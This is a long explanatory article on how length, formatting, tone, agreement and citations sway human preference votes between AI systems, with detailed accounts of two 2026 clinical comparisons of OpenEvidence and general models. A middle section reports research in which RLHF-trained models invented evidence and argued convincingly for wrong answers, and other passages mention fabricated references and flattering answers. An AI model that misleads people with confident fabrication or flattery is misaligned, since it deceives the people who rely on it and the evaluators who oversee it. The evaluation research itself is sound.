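where β is the product's lead at equal length and γ is the effect of each extra word. If a medical product wins 62% of decisive votes, its log-odds are ln(0.62/0.38) = 0.49. If it also writes exactly 200 words more than the general-purpose model every time, all the votes can show is that β + 200γ = 0.49.

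Many values of β and γ fit that equation. With γ = 0, length has no effect and the product would still win 62% of votes at equal length. With γ = 0.00245, β is zero and length explains the whole lead. With γ = 0.00345, β is −0.2 and the product would win only 45% of votes at equal length. More votes of the same kind can't show which values are right, because answer length never varies independently of which model wrote the answer.

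Real answers vary in length, but often not enough. When a match is fairly even, n votes give about as much information about the lead at equal length as

n / (1 + m²/s²)

votes between answers that really were equally long. Here m is the average difference in length and s is its standard deviation. The table applies this to 500 independent decisive votes, with the product writing 200 words more on average and length differences that follow a normal distribution.

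| Standard deviation of the length difference | Pairs in which the general model writes more | Equivalent votes at equal length | Margin of error for the adjusted selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 words | 16% | 250 | 6 points |
| 100 words | 2% | 100 | 10 points |
| 50 words | almost none | 29 | 17 points |
| 20 words | almost none | 5 | 35 points |

The unadjusted margin of error would be about 4 points. In the lower rows, the regression predicts votes on a kind of pair that almost never occurred. It also assumes that each extra word has the same effect, but in the compar:IA results, extra length mattered much more between short answers.

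A ranking of many models faces the same difficulty, because each model's usual answer length can't be separated from its other traits. The estimate of length's effect has to come from how each model's answers vary in length between questions. Compar:IA can estimate the effect fairly precisely by pooling that variation over 116 models and more than 127,000 votes. A tester with two systems could borrow the length coefficient from such a site, but would be assuming that cardiologists react to length as the French public does.

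A better solution is to create the missing variation by having software randomly ask each system for either a brief or a full answer to each question. The product will then write more on some questions, and the general model on others. The tester can compare the systems at similar lengths and measure the effect of asking for a longer answer. This works only if both systems follow requests about length, and it assumes that the instruction doesn't harm one system more than the other.

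### Choosing a remedy

Each way of dealing with presentation changes what the vote measures, and each depends on an assumption that the votes themselves can't confirm.

| Remedy | What the vote then compares | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Leave answers as users see them | The finished products, including their style | Voters' liking for a style is a benefit to users |
| Cap the length | The systems when asked to be brief | Both follow the limit and lose equally little by it |
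| Rewrite to one format | The content that survives rewriting | The rewriting neither adds nor removes anything important |
| Split the votes by length | The systems on pairs of similar length | Those pairs are typical of the rest |
| Publish unadjusted and adjusted results | Preference with and without measured presentation | The regression separates style from quality well enough to be informative |

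When choosing a model to buy, it is usually best to base the main result on unaltered answers, provided voters see them as users would. Scale AI showed voters the raw API output of OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, which didn't consistently use formatting, and both ranked low. Adjusting for formatting moved o3 from 9th place to 5th. A hospital that tested such a model through an API could reject it for a layout problem that might not appear in the app.

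Loading time can also affect votes. When Scale AI adjusted for the other features, people on its site tended to prefer slower answers. Scale AI suggests that they associated waiting with more careful thought, but acknowledges that an unmeasured factor could explain the pattern. Showing stored answers at the same time avoids any effect of loading time.

A cap on length suits settings where users need short answers, such as messages that a doctor reads between patients. The tester should report how many answers exceeded the cap, since those answers keep the advantage it was meant to remove.

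A short program can strip bold text and heading marks from both answers without changing the wording. Rewriting them with a language model is riskier, because the model may drop a warning, correct an error or make a tentative answer sound certain. A clinician should compare a sample of the rewritten answers with the originals before voting begins. The researchers in the NYU clinical study did not match the systems' formats.

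Splitting votes by length, as Feng and colleagues did in their clinical study, needs no regression and is easy to explain. The tester might report separate selection rates for pairs in which the product wrote at least 20% more, pairs in which it wrote at least 20% less, and the rest. If only 60 of 500 pairs were of similar length, the margin of error for that group would be about 13 points. The group may also be unrepresentative, because a product that normally writes at length may be brief only on simple lookups. A tie on those questions is weak evidence about difficult cases.

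Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing unadjusted and adjusted rankings side by side. A large gap between them shows that a result is sensitive to presentation, but not which ranking is correct. The tester should choose in advance which features to adjust for, because the adjusted ranking depends on that choice. In the Zilinskas data, gpt-oss-120b fell 19 places when the researchers adjusted for formatting and 48 when they added length and language. A sponsor that chose afterwards could pick whichever of the three rankings was most favourable.

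They also recommend experiments that vary presentation at random. A buyer can include one in an ordinary vote by having the software strip the formatting from both answers in a randomly chosen half of the pairs. If the medical product wins 62% of decisive votes with formatting and 55% without it, formatting accounts for about 7 points of its selection rate with these voters. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that large, the buyer needs roughly 800 independent decisive votes in each half. If most of the product's lead disappears without formatting, the hospital could try asking the general model for headings and bold text before paying for the product.

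## Fluency, confidence, agreement and citations

Wording can sway votes even after formatting is removed. Voters may favour an answer because it reads smoothly, sounds certain, uses the vocabulary of the field, agrees with the person who asked, or cites sources. They can notice these features in seconds but may need several minutes to check a dose or a legal precedent, so voters who are short of time may judge by the features instead.

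In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), Tom Hosking and two colleagues measured how heavily raters penalise different kinds of error. One group of crowdworkers looked for ten kinds of error in 900 summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most of them AI-written. Another group rated the same texts from 1 to 5. A refusal to answer lowered the rating most, much more than factual errors or misstatements of the source text did.

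Crowdworkers also rated some texts paired with requests that the texts did not answer. They correctly marked these texts as irrelevant, but they also reported more factual errors in them, which looks like a halo effect because a mismatched request doesn't make a fact false.

### Smooth prose and a confident tone

Two current models rarely differ in fluency, because nearly all of them write without mistakes. Even among the 2023 texts, only about 1% had spelling or grammar errors. Fluency probably matters more when voters compare AI answers with those of busy professionals, who may type quickly and not revise.

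Tone varies more between systems. In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues gave models hidden instructions to sound cautious or authoritative, or to use simple or technical language. Crowdworkers looked for factual errors in the resulting 1,500 answers and were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers carefully checked 300 answers themselves to estimate the true error rates. The table gives the share of answers with a factual error, excluding refusals.

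| Instruction to the model | Crowdworkers found errors in | Researchers found errors in |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Short words, simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Long words, technical terms | 4.4% | 18.6% |

Crowdworkers reported the fewest errors in the authoritative answers, although the researchers found errors in about a quarter of them. The cautious answers may have been more accurate partly because they were shorter and made fewer claims.

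The researchers' figures are rough. If they divided their 300 answers evenly among the five instructions, each figure comes from about 60 answers and has a margin of error of around 10 points. They were also testing their own hypothesis. The cautious and authoritative answers may therefore have had similar error rates, but crowdworkers reported errors three times as often in the cautious ones.

Voters who prefer a confident tone should favour whichever system hedges less. That could be a medical product that answers directly where a general chatbot recommends seeing a doctor, or equally the general chatbot, if the product's maker has added warnings for legal reasons. This is an inference, because the experiment tested different instructions on the same models and did not compare specialised products with general ones.

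#### Wrong answers that argue well

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common training method, makes wrong answers harder to catch. In RLHF, a developer trains a reward model on people's judgments and then trains the language model to score highly on it. If people reward answers that sound right, the language model may learn to produce them even when they are wrong.

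In one study, researchers trained a small model, Llama 2 7B, to choose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argue for its choice. In one version, the reward model was trained on Chatbot Arena votes. The 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide whether the model's choice was correct, and were paid twice as much for a correct judgement. They accepted 46.7% of the model's wrong answers before the training and 70.2% afterwards, although the model was no more accurate.

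Ten engineering and computer science students, with ten minutes per program, also accepted more of a model's wrong programs after the model had similar training (47.9%, up from 29.6%). They spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so carelessness doesn't explain the change.

The trained model was better at inventing evidence and keeping its argument consistent. The untrained model's answers sometimes started with support for one option and ended with support for the other, which revealed the mistake.

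The ICLR blog post *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* identifies serious faults in this training. The code cut the passages so short that 86–88% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer, and the reward model never received the passage. The model therefore had little chance to learn to answer correctly, though it could still learn to be persuasive. In a re-run with a newer model, the full passages and a few other changes, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. The re-run covered only one of the three setups and did not use human evaluators.

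The critique greatly weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people. But the evaluators still accepted most of the trained model's wrong answers, despite being paid to catch them. Lack of time was probably a large part of the problem. They had three minutes, and the average passage was about 5,000 tokens, or some 3,700 words, which takes roughly 15 minutes to read.

A general-purpose model without search may be in a similar position when a doctor asks about a guideline published last month. It lacks the facts but can still write a persuasive answer. A voter who doesn't know the guideline might prefer that answer to a correct but less polished one from a medical product.

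### Technical vocabulary

Members of the public don't seem to like technical terms for their own sake, even though such terms can make a writer seem knowledgeable. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested jargon the same way they tested length, by rewriting answers to 100 everyday questions in a technical and a plain version. One technical version, for example, states that exercise "facilitates hemodynamic homeostasis". Among the 91 pairs with a clear majority, the technical version won only 20.9% (95% interval roughly 14% to 30%), so an individual voter would probably choose it about 30% of the time.

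In ordinary preference data, however, answers with jargon beat answers without it 54.4% of the time. This is probably because answers with technical terms also tend to contain more expert knowledge, which the rewriting was meant to hold constant. The versions also differed unusually widely, because the researchers simplified one for non-experts and made the other as technical as they could.

Hosking and colleagues found fewer errors in the technical answers than in the simple ones, which fits the idea that technical language can accompany accuracy, though the difference is within the margin of error. Crowdworkers reported about the same number of errors in both.

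None of these voters were professionals reading about their own field. To a nephrologist, "hyperkalaemia" is shorter and more exact than a plain-English description, so technical vocabulary will probably favour a specialised product when professionals vote and a general-purpose model when patients do. A vendor that tests a patient leaflet on doctors could easily choose a version that patients would not prefer.

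### Agreement with the person asking

People often include an opinion in a question, as when a doctor asks, "This is viral, so I can skip the antibiotics, right?" Agreement is pleasant to read and saves the doctor from reconsidering. It may also be correct, so preferring answers that agree isn't necessarily a bias.

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) examined the helpfulness votes in a set of Anthropic preference data, using a regression on 23 features of the answers. Other things being equal, people somewhat favoured answers that matched the user's beliefs. They also favoured truthful answers.

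*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a larger study by Meta researchers, separates justified agreement from flattery. It used an AI grader to rate how far each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. The grader matched human judgments on about 92% of test cases. The table covers three sets of human preferences. Its last column, calculated from the others, leaves out pairs in which both answers agreed with the user equally.

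| Source of preferences | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Preferred answer less agreeable | More agreeable answer's share when the two differed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic crowdworkers | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 59% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 59% |
| Community Alignment (people in five countries) | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 52% |

These differences are modest, and some reflect good judgment. When Chatbot Arena users had made a valid factual claim, they preferred the more agreeable answer 14.2 percentage points more often than the less agreeable one. More worryingly, the gap was 23.4 points when they had made an invalid claim about a moral or personal matter. In Community Alignment, the corresponding gap was −2.3 points, a slight preference for the less agreeable answer.

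The 23.4-point figure may be imprecise, since some of the study's categories have only about 100 comparisons, which would give a margin of error of around 13 points. High stakes didn't have a consistent effect either, as they were associated with a stronger preference for agreement on Chatbot Arena but a weaker one among Anthropic's crowdworkers.

Arena's pairs usually come from two different models, so the more agreeable model may also be better in other ways. Bharadwaj and colleagues avoided this problem by making flattering and neutral versions of the same answers to opinionated questions, such as whether modern art is "just lazy". People chose the flattering version about half the time, but with 85 clear results the true figure could be between about 39% and 61%, so people may still moderately favour or disfavour flattery. AI judges chose the flattering version 75–85% of the time, which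 is another reason not to replace human voters with them.

If flattery affects a professional comparison, it will probably favour a general-purpose model that its developer has tuned on public votes, but the evidence suggests a small advantage at most. A product that remembers its users may also be more likely to agree with them when it should not. Across 14 models, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a matching user profile directly before the question raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points. Testers usually send each question without a profile, so a blind vote would miss this effect.

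### Citations

A citation tells the reader that a claim can be checked. Voters may give an answer credit for this without opening the source.

For *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected about 12,000 votes on models that search the web. Answers with more citations won more often (Bradley–Terry coefficient 0.209). If the units are standard deviations, as in the LMSYS method that the study follows, one unit corresponds to 23% higher odds of winning, or 55% of votes in an otherwise even match. Length had a larger coefficient, 0.334.

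The researchers then used a language model to compare each cited page in about 800 conversations with the claim it was meant to support. The coefficient was 0.29 for the number of supporting citations and almost the same, 0.27, for the number of irrelevant ones. Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant association with votes. Some irrelevant citations were to pages on a related subject. Others were attached to claims that went slightly beyond the source, and a reader would notice this only by opening the page and reading closely.

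These are correlations, as Miroyan and colleagues acknowledge. A thorough answer may make more claims and so have more citations, both supporting and irrelevant, and voters may have been rewarding thoroughness. Still, if voters had regularly opened the sources, supporting citations should have had a clear advantage over irrelevant ones.

The number of sources an answer cited mattered more than their type. Answers that cited technology sites, community blogs or social media received slightly more votes, and those that cited Wikipedia received slightly fewer. This doesn't show that voters prefer weak sources, because the Wikipedia articles may have been too broad or out of date for the question.

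A separate test compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with and without search on Arena's ordinary text site, with the citations hidden. The version with search won 143 votes and the version without it won 156, with 245 ties. Search helped with factual lookups but gave no overall advantage. On the search site, the version without search lost to search-equipped models by 90 votes to 126, with 99 ties. The visible citations may not explain the difference, because people asked different questions there and the opponents included other models.

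Citations should help products built around retrieval, as many medical and legal products are. The advantage will probably be largest when the tester has switched off the general model's search. The sources may not need to be real to have this effect. In Ben Shitrit and colleagues' study, the five Israeli physicians were as satisfied with o1, which invented most of its references, as with OpenEvidence, which invented none.

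### Sixteen law professors

Salinas and colleagues tested several of these effects on professors in their own area of expertise. The researchers chose 40 contracts questions from those the professors had submitted. Ten asked about a case or statute, ten about a legal doctrine, ten about how the law applies to invented facts, and ten about policy. Each professor answered ten questions that colleagues had written, aiming to spend at most three minutes on each and do no research.

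Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM, which had access to the casebook, answered all 40 questions. In each blind vote, a professor chose the answer they would rather give a student and could flag either answer as harmful to learning.

| Measure | Gemini 2.5 Pro | NotebookLM | Professors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of votes won against professors | 75.9% | 74.8% | – |
| Share won against the other AI system | about 60% | about 40% | – |
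| Average share of voters who flagged an answer as harmful | 3.4% | 3.6% | 12.1% |

Each of the sixteen voters chose the AI systems over their colleagues at least 56% of the time. The systems' lead was similar for all four kinds of question. Individual professors varied much more, winning between 3% and 51% of their votes against the AI systems.

The harm flags varied too, with average rates from 1% for one professor's answers to almost 40% for another's. The voters who raised the flags also chose the winners, so a halo effect may have widened the gap between people and AI. The three-minute target put the professors at a disadvantage. The results compare AI answers with what a professor might type between classes. This is a fair model of office hours, but the results don't test how well professors know contract law.

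#### What the casebook added

The professors usually preferred plain Gemini to NotebookLM, so access to the casebook did not produce answers they liked better. Comparing each system only with human experts would not have shown this. The two systems did almost equally well against the professors, and from those results the Bradley–Terry formula predicts that Gemini would win about 52% of direct votes, not the 60% it actually received. A buyer choosing between two products should therefore compare them directly, even if both have already beaten the same professionals.

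The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the casebook. The researchers told NotebookLM to use the casebook as its main source and not to cite cases found elsewhere, but they placed no such restriction on Gemini. They also told both systems not to sound as if they had done research. This made the answers more like office-hours conversation but probably removed the visible sourcing that might have won NotebookLM votes.

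In a later test, a commercial tutor that was built on Gemini 2.5 Pro and also had the casebook ranked below plain Gemini. An AI judge did the voting in that test. The judge had agreed with the professors' majority about as often as the most typical professor did, so the result is useful, but it is weaker evidence than the professors' own votes.

First-year contract law is a standard subject, and Gemini's training had probably covered most of the casebook's content. A law firm therefore can't use this result to decide whether to give a model last week's judgments or the firm's own contracts, which a general model can't access without retrieval.

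#### How much style explained

Salinas and colleagues also measured seven features of each answer by counting words and sentence patterns. The table shows how the odds of winning change when each feature increases by one standard deviation, calculated from their coefficients.

| Feature | Change in odds of winning | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
| Length | +89% | yes |
| Teaching support, such as questions to the student | −31% | yes |
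| Reading ease | −23% | yes |
| Confident tone | +6% | no |
| "Legal anchors" | −6% | no |
| Nuanced reasoning | +2% | no |
| Structure | −1% | no |

Length was the strongest predictor, even though the researchers had asked the AI systems to keep to the professors' usual range. More surprisingly, the professors tended to choose the text that was harder to read, as measured by a formula based on word and sentence length. They may have liked legal vocabulary, or exact statements of the law may need longer sentences.

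The researchers then predicted each vote from these features alone. The AI systems won more often than predicted, especially where the features most favoured the professor. These style features therefore explain part of the preference, but the study gives no single figure for how much.

The unexplained part may reflect something other than legal quality, such as polish, which none of the features measured and which hurried answers may have had less of. But the analysis may also overstate the effect of style, because it had no separate term for whether an answer came from an AI system. If AI answers were both longer and better reasoned, the analysis would have attributed some of the effect of the reasoning to length.

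### How far expertise protects voters

Style can influence experts too, but they have an advantage when they already know the answer. A contracts professor can recognise a misstated doctrine without looking anything up. The dietitians and psychologists in Szymanski and colleagues' study noticed dangerous advice in the same way.

Experts may also be less swayed by a confident tone. Tone had no clear association with the law professors' votes, although the 95% interval includes an increase of up to 16% in the odds of winning. The contrast with Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers is only suggestive, because the two studies measured tone differently and the professors weren't looking for errors.

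Experts seem better at rejecting vague answers. Bharadwaj and colleagues compared specific answers to questions about language research with vague ones that touched on many topics. Three experts chose the vague version far less often than reward models, which picked it about 61% of the time. But the experts had co-written the study and knew what it was testing.

The votes of the law professors and of the lawyers in *JudgmentBench* suggest that experts find length harder to resist, or at least harder to separate from quality.

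Time pressure reduces an expert's advantage. The instructions to the law professors suggested casting 150 votes in about two hours, and pilot votes had taken an average of 45 seconds, which is about how long it takes to read two 90-word answers. That may be enough time for a professor who knows the doctrine, but not for anyone who needs to look up a case.

Experts would probably lose much of their protection outside their specialty, because they would have to look up what a specialist remembers, but there is little direct evidence on this. Salinas and colleagues repeated their analysis without the answers that professors had written on unfamiliar topics, and the results barely changed. They did not repeat it without the votes that people had cast on unfamiliar topics. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that they did not compare evaluators of different ability.

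A hospital can measure how well its panel resists a confident tone by planting errors in copies of answers, half written cautiously and half confidently. Suppose clinicians reject 80% of the cautious wrong answers and 60% of the confident ones. The confident tone has then let an extra one in five wrong answers win. Detecting a difference that large would take about 80 independent votes on each kind of copy. Repeating the test with a strict time limit, or with questions from another specialty, would show how much of its resistance the panel loses under those conditions.

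### When clarity and sources deserve votes

Professionals need some of these qualities, so it would be a mistake to treat them all as biases. A nurse can misread a correct dose in a badly written answer. Firm wording is helpful when the evidence is strong, and hedging every sentence makes it hard to see which points are in doubt. A lawyer has to verify every case before citing it in court, so an answer with working links saves time compared with an equally accurate one without them.

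Trusting a sign of quality without checking it can also be reasonable. Suppose answers with references are right 90% of the time and answers without them 80% of the time, independently of each other. When a doctor compares one of each and exactly one is right, it is the one with references 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.08) = 69% of the time, so a doctor who can't check either answer should choose that one.

That advantage disappears if a developer learns to add references without improving the answers. Both kinds of answer would then be right 80% of the time, and voters could not use the references to tell which was correct. Voters who still trusted the references would favour the developer's answers even though they were no more accurate. The almost equal coefficients for supporting and irrelevant citations in *Search Arena* suggest that this strategy could win votes.

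A tester can check citations by having someone open a random sample from each system and record whether each page exists and supports the claim. With 100 citations per system, the margin of error is at most about 10 percentage points. If a legal product wins the vote and nearly all its citations pass this check, a law firm can count them as a benefit worth paying for. If many fail, the firm's lawyers will have to check every reference, which may take more time than the product saves.

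## Two clinical studies from 2026 that reached opposite results

Two studies published in June 2026 compared OpenEvidence, a free AI search product for doctors, with general-purpose models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In both, physicians judged answers to real clinical questions without knowing which system had written them. They rated the general models higher in one study and preferred OpenEvidence in the other.

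Researchers at NYU Langone Health published the first study, *General-Purpose Large Language Models Outperform Specialized Clinical AI Tools on Medical Benchmarks*, in *Nature Medicine* on 12 June. Palmer (2026) reports in *Clinical chatbots are taking medicine by storm. Should doctors trust them?* that three days later OpenEvidence asked a second group of researchers to run another comparison. Feng and colleagues released the resulting preprint within two weeks and named their question set Real-POCQi, for "real-world point-of-care queries".

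### The NYU Langone study

The clinicians in the NYU study rated each answer from 1 to 4 rather than voting between pairs of answers, so the study has no selection rates.

NYU Langone gives its staff a private version of GPT that meets the US privacy rules for patient data. The researchers sampled 100 anonymised questions that clinicians had asked it during routine care, and put them to six systems. Three were general models, two were the clinical products OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, and the last was Google's AI Overview, the summary that appears with search results. Twelve US physicians rated the answers on clinical correctness, completeness, safety and clarity for clinicians. Three of them, chosen at random, rated each answer, for a total of 1,800 sets of ratings (100 × 6 × 3).

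The results in the table come from the study's *Peer Review File* (Vishwanath and colleagues, 2026), which contains the reviewers' comments and the researchers' replies.

| System | Mean rating (1–4) | Questions refused |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.62 | 1–3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.54 | 1–3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.52 | 1–3% |
| Google AI Overview | 3.27 | 6% |
| OpenEvidence | 3.24 | 1–3% |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 3.17 | 19% |

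The three general models ranked above the other three systems, and the only statistically significant differences were between these two groups. The two clinical products were therefore not significantly better than a free search summary.

The 0.28-point gap between Claude and OpenEvidence is hard to translate into a preference, because OpenEvidence's answers could have been one point worse on about a quarter of ratings or much worse on a few. The meaning of UpToDate's 3.17 average also depends heavily on how the study counted refusals. If every refusal scored 1 on all four qualities, UpToDate's other answers would have averaged about 3.7, roughly level with Gemini's. If the study left refusals out, the answers UpToDate did give averaged 3.17.

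OpenEvidence averaged 2.84 on clarity, the lowest of the six systems. The researchers described its correctness as comparable and concluded that "its weakness was communication, not knowledge". If the overall rating is a simple average of the four qualities, OpenEvidence averaged 3.37 on the other three, and raising its clarity to that level would have closed about half its gap with Claude.

The physicians' written comments suggest that communication was not OpenEvidence's only problem. The researchers sorted 101 comments attached to scores of 1 or 2 by type of error, and a comment could count under several types. OpenEvidence received 13 of the 18 complaints about disorganised answers. It also received 12 complaints about missing safety-critical information, compared with four each for GPT-5.2 and Claude and two for Gemini. Complaints about factual errors were nearly even, with four for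 OpenEvidence and one to three for each general model. These counts are rough because comments were optional and the researchers devised the categories afterwards.

The physicians could also flag harmful or invented content, and the flags did not differ significantly between systems. With only 100 questions, that is weak evidence that the systems were equally safe.

#### Noisy ratings, consistent rankings

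Physicians who rated the same answer often gave it different scores. Krippendorff's alpha, which resembles kappa but handles more than two raters, was only 0.10 to 0.20, although 89–95% of pairs of ratings were no more than one point apart. When the researchers reduced the scale to acceptable (3 or 4) and unacceptable (1 or 2), they reported a different coefficient of 0.55 to 0.83. It equals twice the proportion of agreement, minus one, so physicians agreed on about 78–92% of answers.

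The physicians agreed much more on the overall ranking. All twelve placed the three general models above the two clinical products. Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for unrelated rankings to 1 for identical ones, was 0.651. For twelve raters, that corresponds to an average rank correlation of about 0.62 between pairs.

These results are compatible because each physician rated about 25 answers from each system. Averaging 25 noisy ratings can reveal a small difference that a single rating would miss. The general models' lead in this study is therefore unlikely to be due to chance in which physicians rated which answers, though it could still come from the questions or from how the researchers collected the answers.

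### The Real-POCQi study

Feng and colleagues did use pairwise votes. For each pair of answers, a physician judged which was more accurate, more useful for clinical care, better sourced, easier to verify and more complete. On each dimension, the physician could rate one answer much better or somewhat better, or rate the two about equal.

OpenEvidence supplied 3,600 questions that its users had asked between 7 and 14 June, 100 from each of 36 specialties. Half included information about a patient. The software gave physicians questions from their own specialty, and 149 physicians compared 1,156 pairs of answers to 620 of the questions. They took a median of about two minutes per pair.

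The main analysis covers the physicians who saw only the text of the answers, without citations. The table shows each system's win difference, in percentage points, averaged over its three opponents.

| Dimension | OpenEvidence | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | +24.7 | −21.1 | −1.5 | −2.1 |
| Clinical utility | +29.6 | −19.4 | −13.7 | +3.5 |
| Source quality | +38.8 | −22.1 | −14.1 | −2.7 |
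| Completeness | +30.9 | −30.2 | −3.8 | +3.1 |
| Verifiability | +26.2 | −18.0 | −8.6 | +0.5 |

The 95% interval for OpenEvidence's lead in accuracy runs from 18.4 to 30.8 points. It hardly changed when the researchers accounted for each physician having judged several pairs. Chance is therefore not a plausible explanation for this result either.

Physicians rated OpenEvidence more accurate than GPT-5.5 in 45.0% of comparisons and less accurate in 14.7%. The other 40.3% were ties, so OpenEvidence won 75% of decisive votes (45.0 / 59.7) but less than half of all comparisons. It won 40.6% of comparisons with Gemini and 38.1% with Claude. The preprint is inconsistent about whether these percentages include physicians who saw citations.

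Most of the wins on accuracy were slight. When Feng and colleagues counted only "much better" as a win, OpenEvidence's lead on accuracy fell to 9.6 points.

#### Length, citations and familiarity

Feng and colleagues repeated the analysis under several conditions. OpenEvidence led on every dimension in all of them, but its margin varied widely.

| OpenEvidence's win difference, in points | Accuracy | Clinical utility | Completeness | Source quality | Verifiability |
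|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text only (main analysis) | 24.7 | 29.6 | 30.9 | 38.8 | 26.2 |
| Text with citations | 35.7 | 46.2 | 51.6 | 59.3 | 59.7 |
| Its answer was the longer | 35.9 | 43.6 | 54.6 | 55.6 | 43.5 |
| Its answer was the shorter | 17.2 | 22.3 | 12.1 | 30.6 | 28.1 |
| Physicians with an OpenEvidence account | 33.8 | 41.2 | 44.3 | 46.7 | 40.6 |
| Physicians without an account | 22.6 | 28.7 | 30.6 | 44.3 | 33.7 |
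| HealthBench questions | 14.1 | 24.7 | 18.8 | 27.6 | 25.3 |
| Only "much better" counted | 9.6 | 19.9 | 17.3 | 19.0 | 11.8 |

Every system did better when its answer was the longer one. On accuracy, each general model won more comparisons than it lost when its answer was longer, and lost more than it won when its answer was shorter. GPT-5.5 wrote the shorter answer in 83.4% of its pairs, which probably contributed to its last place. OpenEvidence still led when its own answers were shorter, so length doesn't explain its win. This check is fairly crude because it treats an answer that is ten words shorter the same as one that is 300 words shorter.

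Software randomly assigned about a third of the physicians to see each answer's citations as well as its text. In that group, OpenEvidence's lead was 11 points larger on accuracy (margin of error about 10 points) and 21 points larger on completeness (about 12 points). References may help a reader judge accuracy, but they add little to how completely an answer covers a question, so the larger lead on completeness looks like a halo effect. Alternatively, some physicians may have recognised OpenEvidence by the style of its citations. Feng and colleagues foresaw this risk, so they made the text-only group their main analysis.

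OpenEvidence's widest lead in the text-only group was on source quality, although those physicians couldn't see the list of sources. Answers often name a guideline in the text, which gave the physicians some basis for judging. They may also have assumed that the answer they liked better had better sources.

Familiarity had a similar effect. OpenEvidence led on accuracy by 33.8 points among physicians with an account and by 22.6 among those without one. Doctors who use the product may recognise its answers, be used to its style, or have chosen it because they already liked such answers. The lead among non-users can't come from habit, so familiarity explains at most part of the result.

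#### Who answered the survey

OpenEvidence emailed 12,000 physicians, and only 1.2% completed the evaluation. Physicians with an account were more likely to complete it (1.6%) than those without one (1.0%). The non-users who took part had chosen to answer an email from OpenEvidence, so they may have viewed it more favourably than other non-users did. Blinding limits the effect of any such bias, because a physician who favours OpenEvidence still has to guess which answer it wrote.

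Physicians in this study did not agree closely either. Two physicians who judged the same pair gave grades within one step of each other on a given dimension about 75% of the time, compared with the 52% expected if they chose among the five grades at random. Weighted kappa was 0.23 to 0.38 on four dimensions and 0.09 on verifiability.

### How the designs differed

The two studies differed in nearly every design choice. The table shows which side each difference could have helped and whether outsiders can check this.

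| Choice | NYU Langone | Feng and colleagues | Possible effect | Can outsiders test it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 100 from the hospital's own GPT | 620 from OpenEvidence users | Helps general models at NYU and OpenEvidence in the other study | Partly, with HealthBench questions |
| General models | GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 | Newer versions should help the general models in the second study | Partly, because Gemini is in both |
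| OpenEvidence version | February 2026 | 15 June 2026 | Helps OpenEvidence in the second study if it had improved | No |
| Access to OpenEvidence | Website, by hand | API | Hurts OpenEvidence at NYU if copying damaged the layout | No |
| Ballot | Separate ratings on four qualities | Pairwise votes on five dimensions | Clarity hurt OpenEvidence, while sourcing helped it | Partly, on the shared qualities |
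| Judges | 12, with no known matching by specialty | 149, matched by specialty | Unclear | Partly, by comparing users with non-users |
| Citations | Not rated | Two dimensions concern sources, and a third of physicians saw citations | Helps OpenEvidence in the second study | Yes, in the second study |
| Answer length | Left as it was | Left as it was, with results split by length | Helps whichever system writes more | Yes, in the second study |
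| Who ran it | NYU researchers | OpenEvidence collected the data and paid the physicians | Could help OpenEvidence in the second study | Only in part |
| Data released | Rubric and sample questions | Questions, answers, ratings and code | Affects checking, not the result | – |

#### Why the questions can't be the whole explanation

Jean Feng told Palmer that the choice of questions was one potential reason for the opposite results. Eric Oermann, the NYU study's senior author, said NYU's physicians tended to ask GPT short questions, while the questions put to OpenEvidence were far longer. But none of the 20 questions in the preprint's random sample is longer than 30 words, and one reads only "Management of pelvic inflammatory disease". Anyone can measure the length of all 620 of the preprint's questions, but the NYU questions are unpublished, so outsiders can't compare the two sets.

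Both studies also used questions from OpenAI's HealthBench. At NYU, a panel of three AI judges scored answers to 500 of these questions against written rubrics, and the general models scored higher. Feng and colleagues had physicians compare answers to 187 of them, and OpenEvidence led by 14.1 points on accuracy. The source of the questions may have affected the size of each lead, but it can't be the only reason the studies had different winners.

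The NYU comparison on HealthBench and MedQA had a separate flaw. The researchers used OpenEvidence answers from September 2025 and UpToDate answers from November 2025, but accessed the general models in February 2026. The general models therefore had up to five months of extra development. This doesn't affect the physicians' ratings, for which the researchers queried every system in February.

#### Gemini 3.1 Pro in both studies

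Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest rating in the NYU study, which used a preview version, but lost to OpenEvidence in Feng and colleagues' study. Upgrades to the general models can't explain the reversal, because Gemini was nearly the same in both studies and the other two general models were newer in the study they lost. An improvement in OpenEvidence between February and June could explain it, but outsiders can't tell how much the product changed without version numbers.

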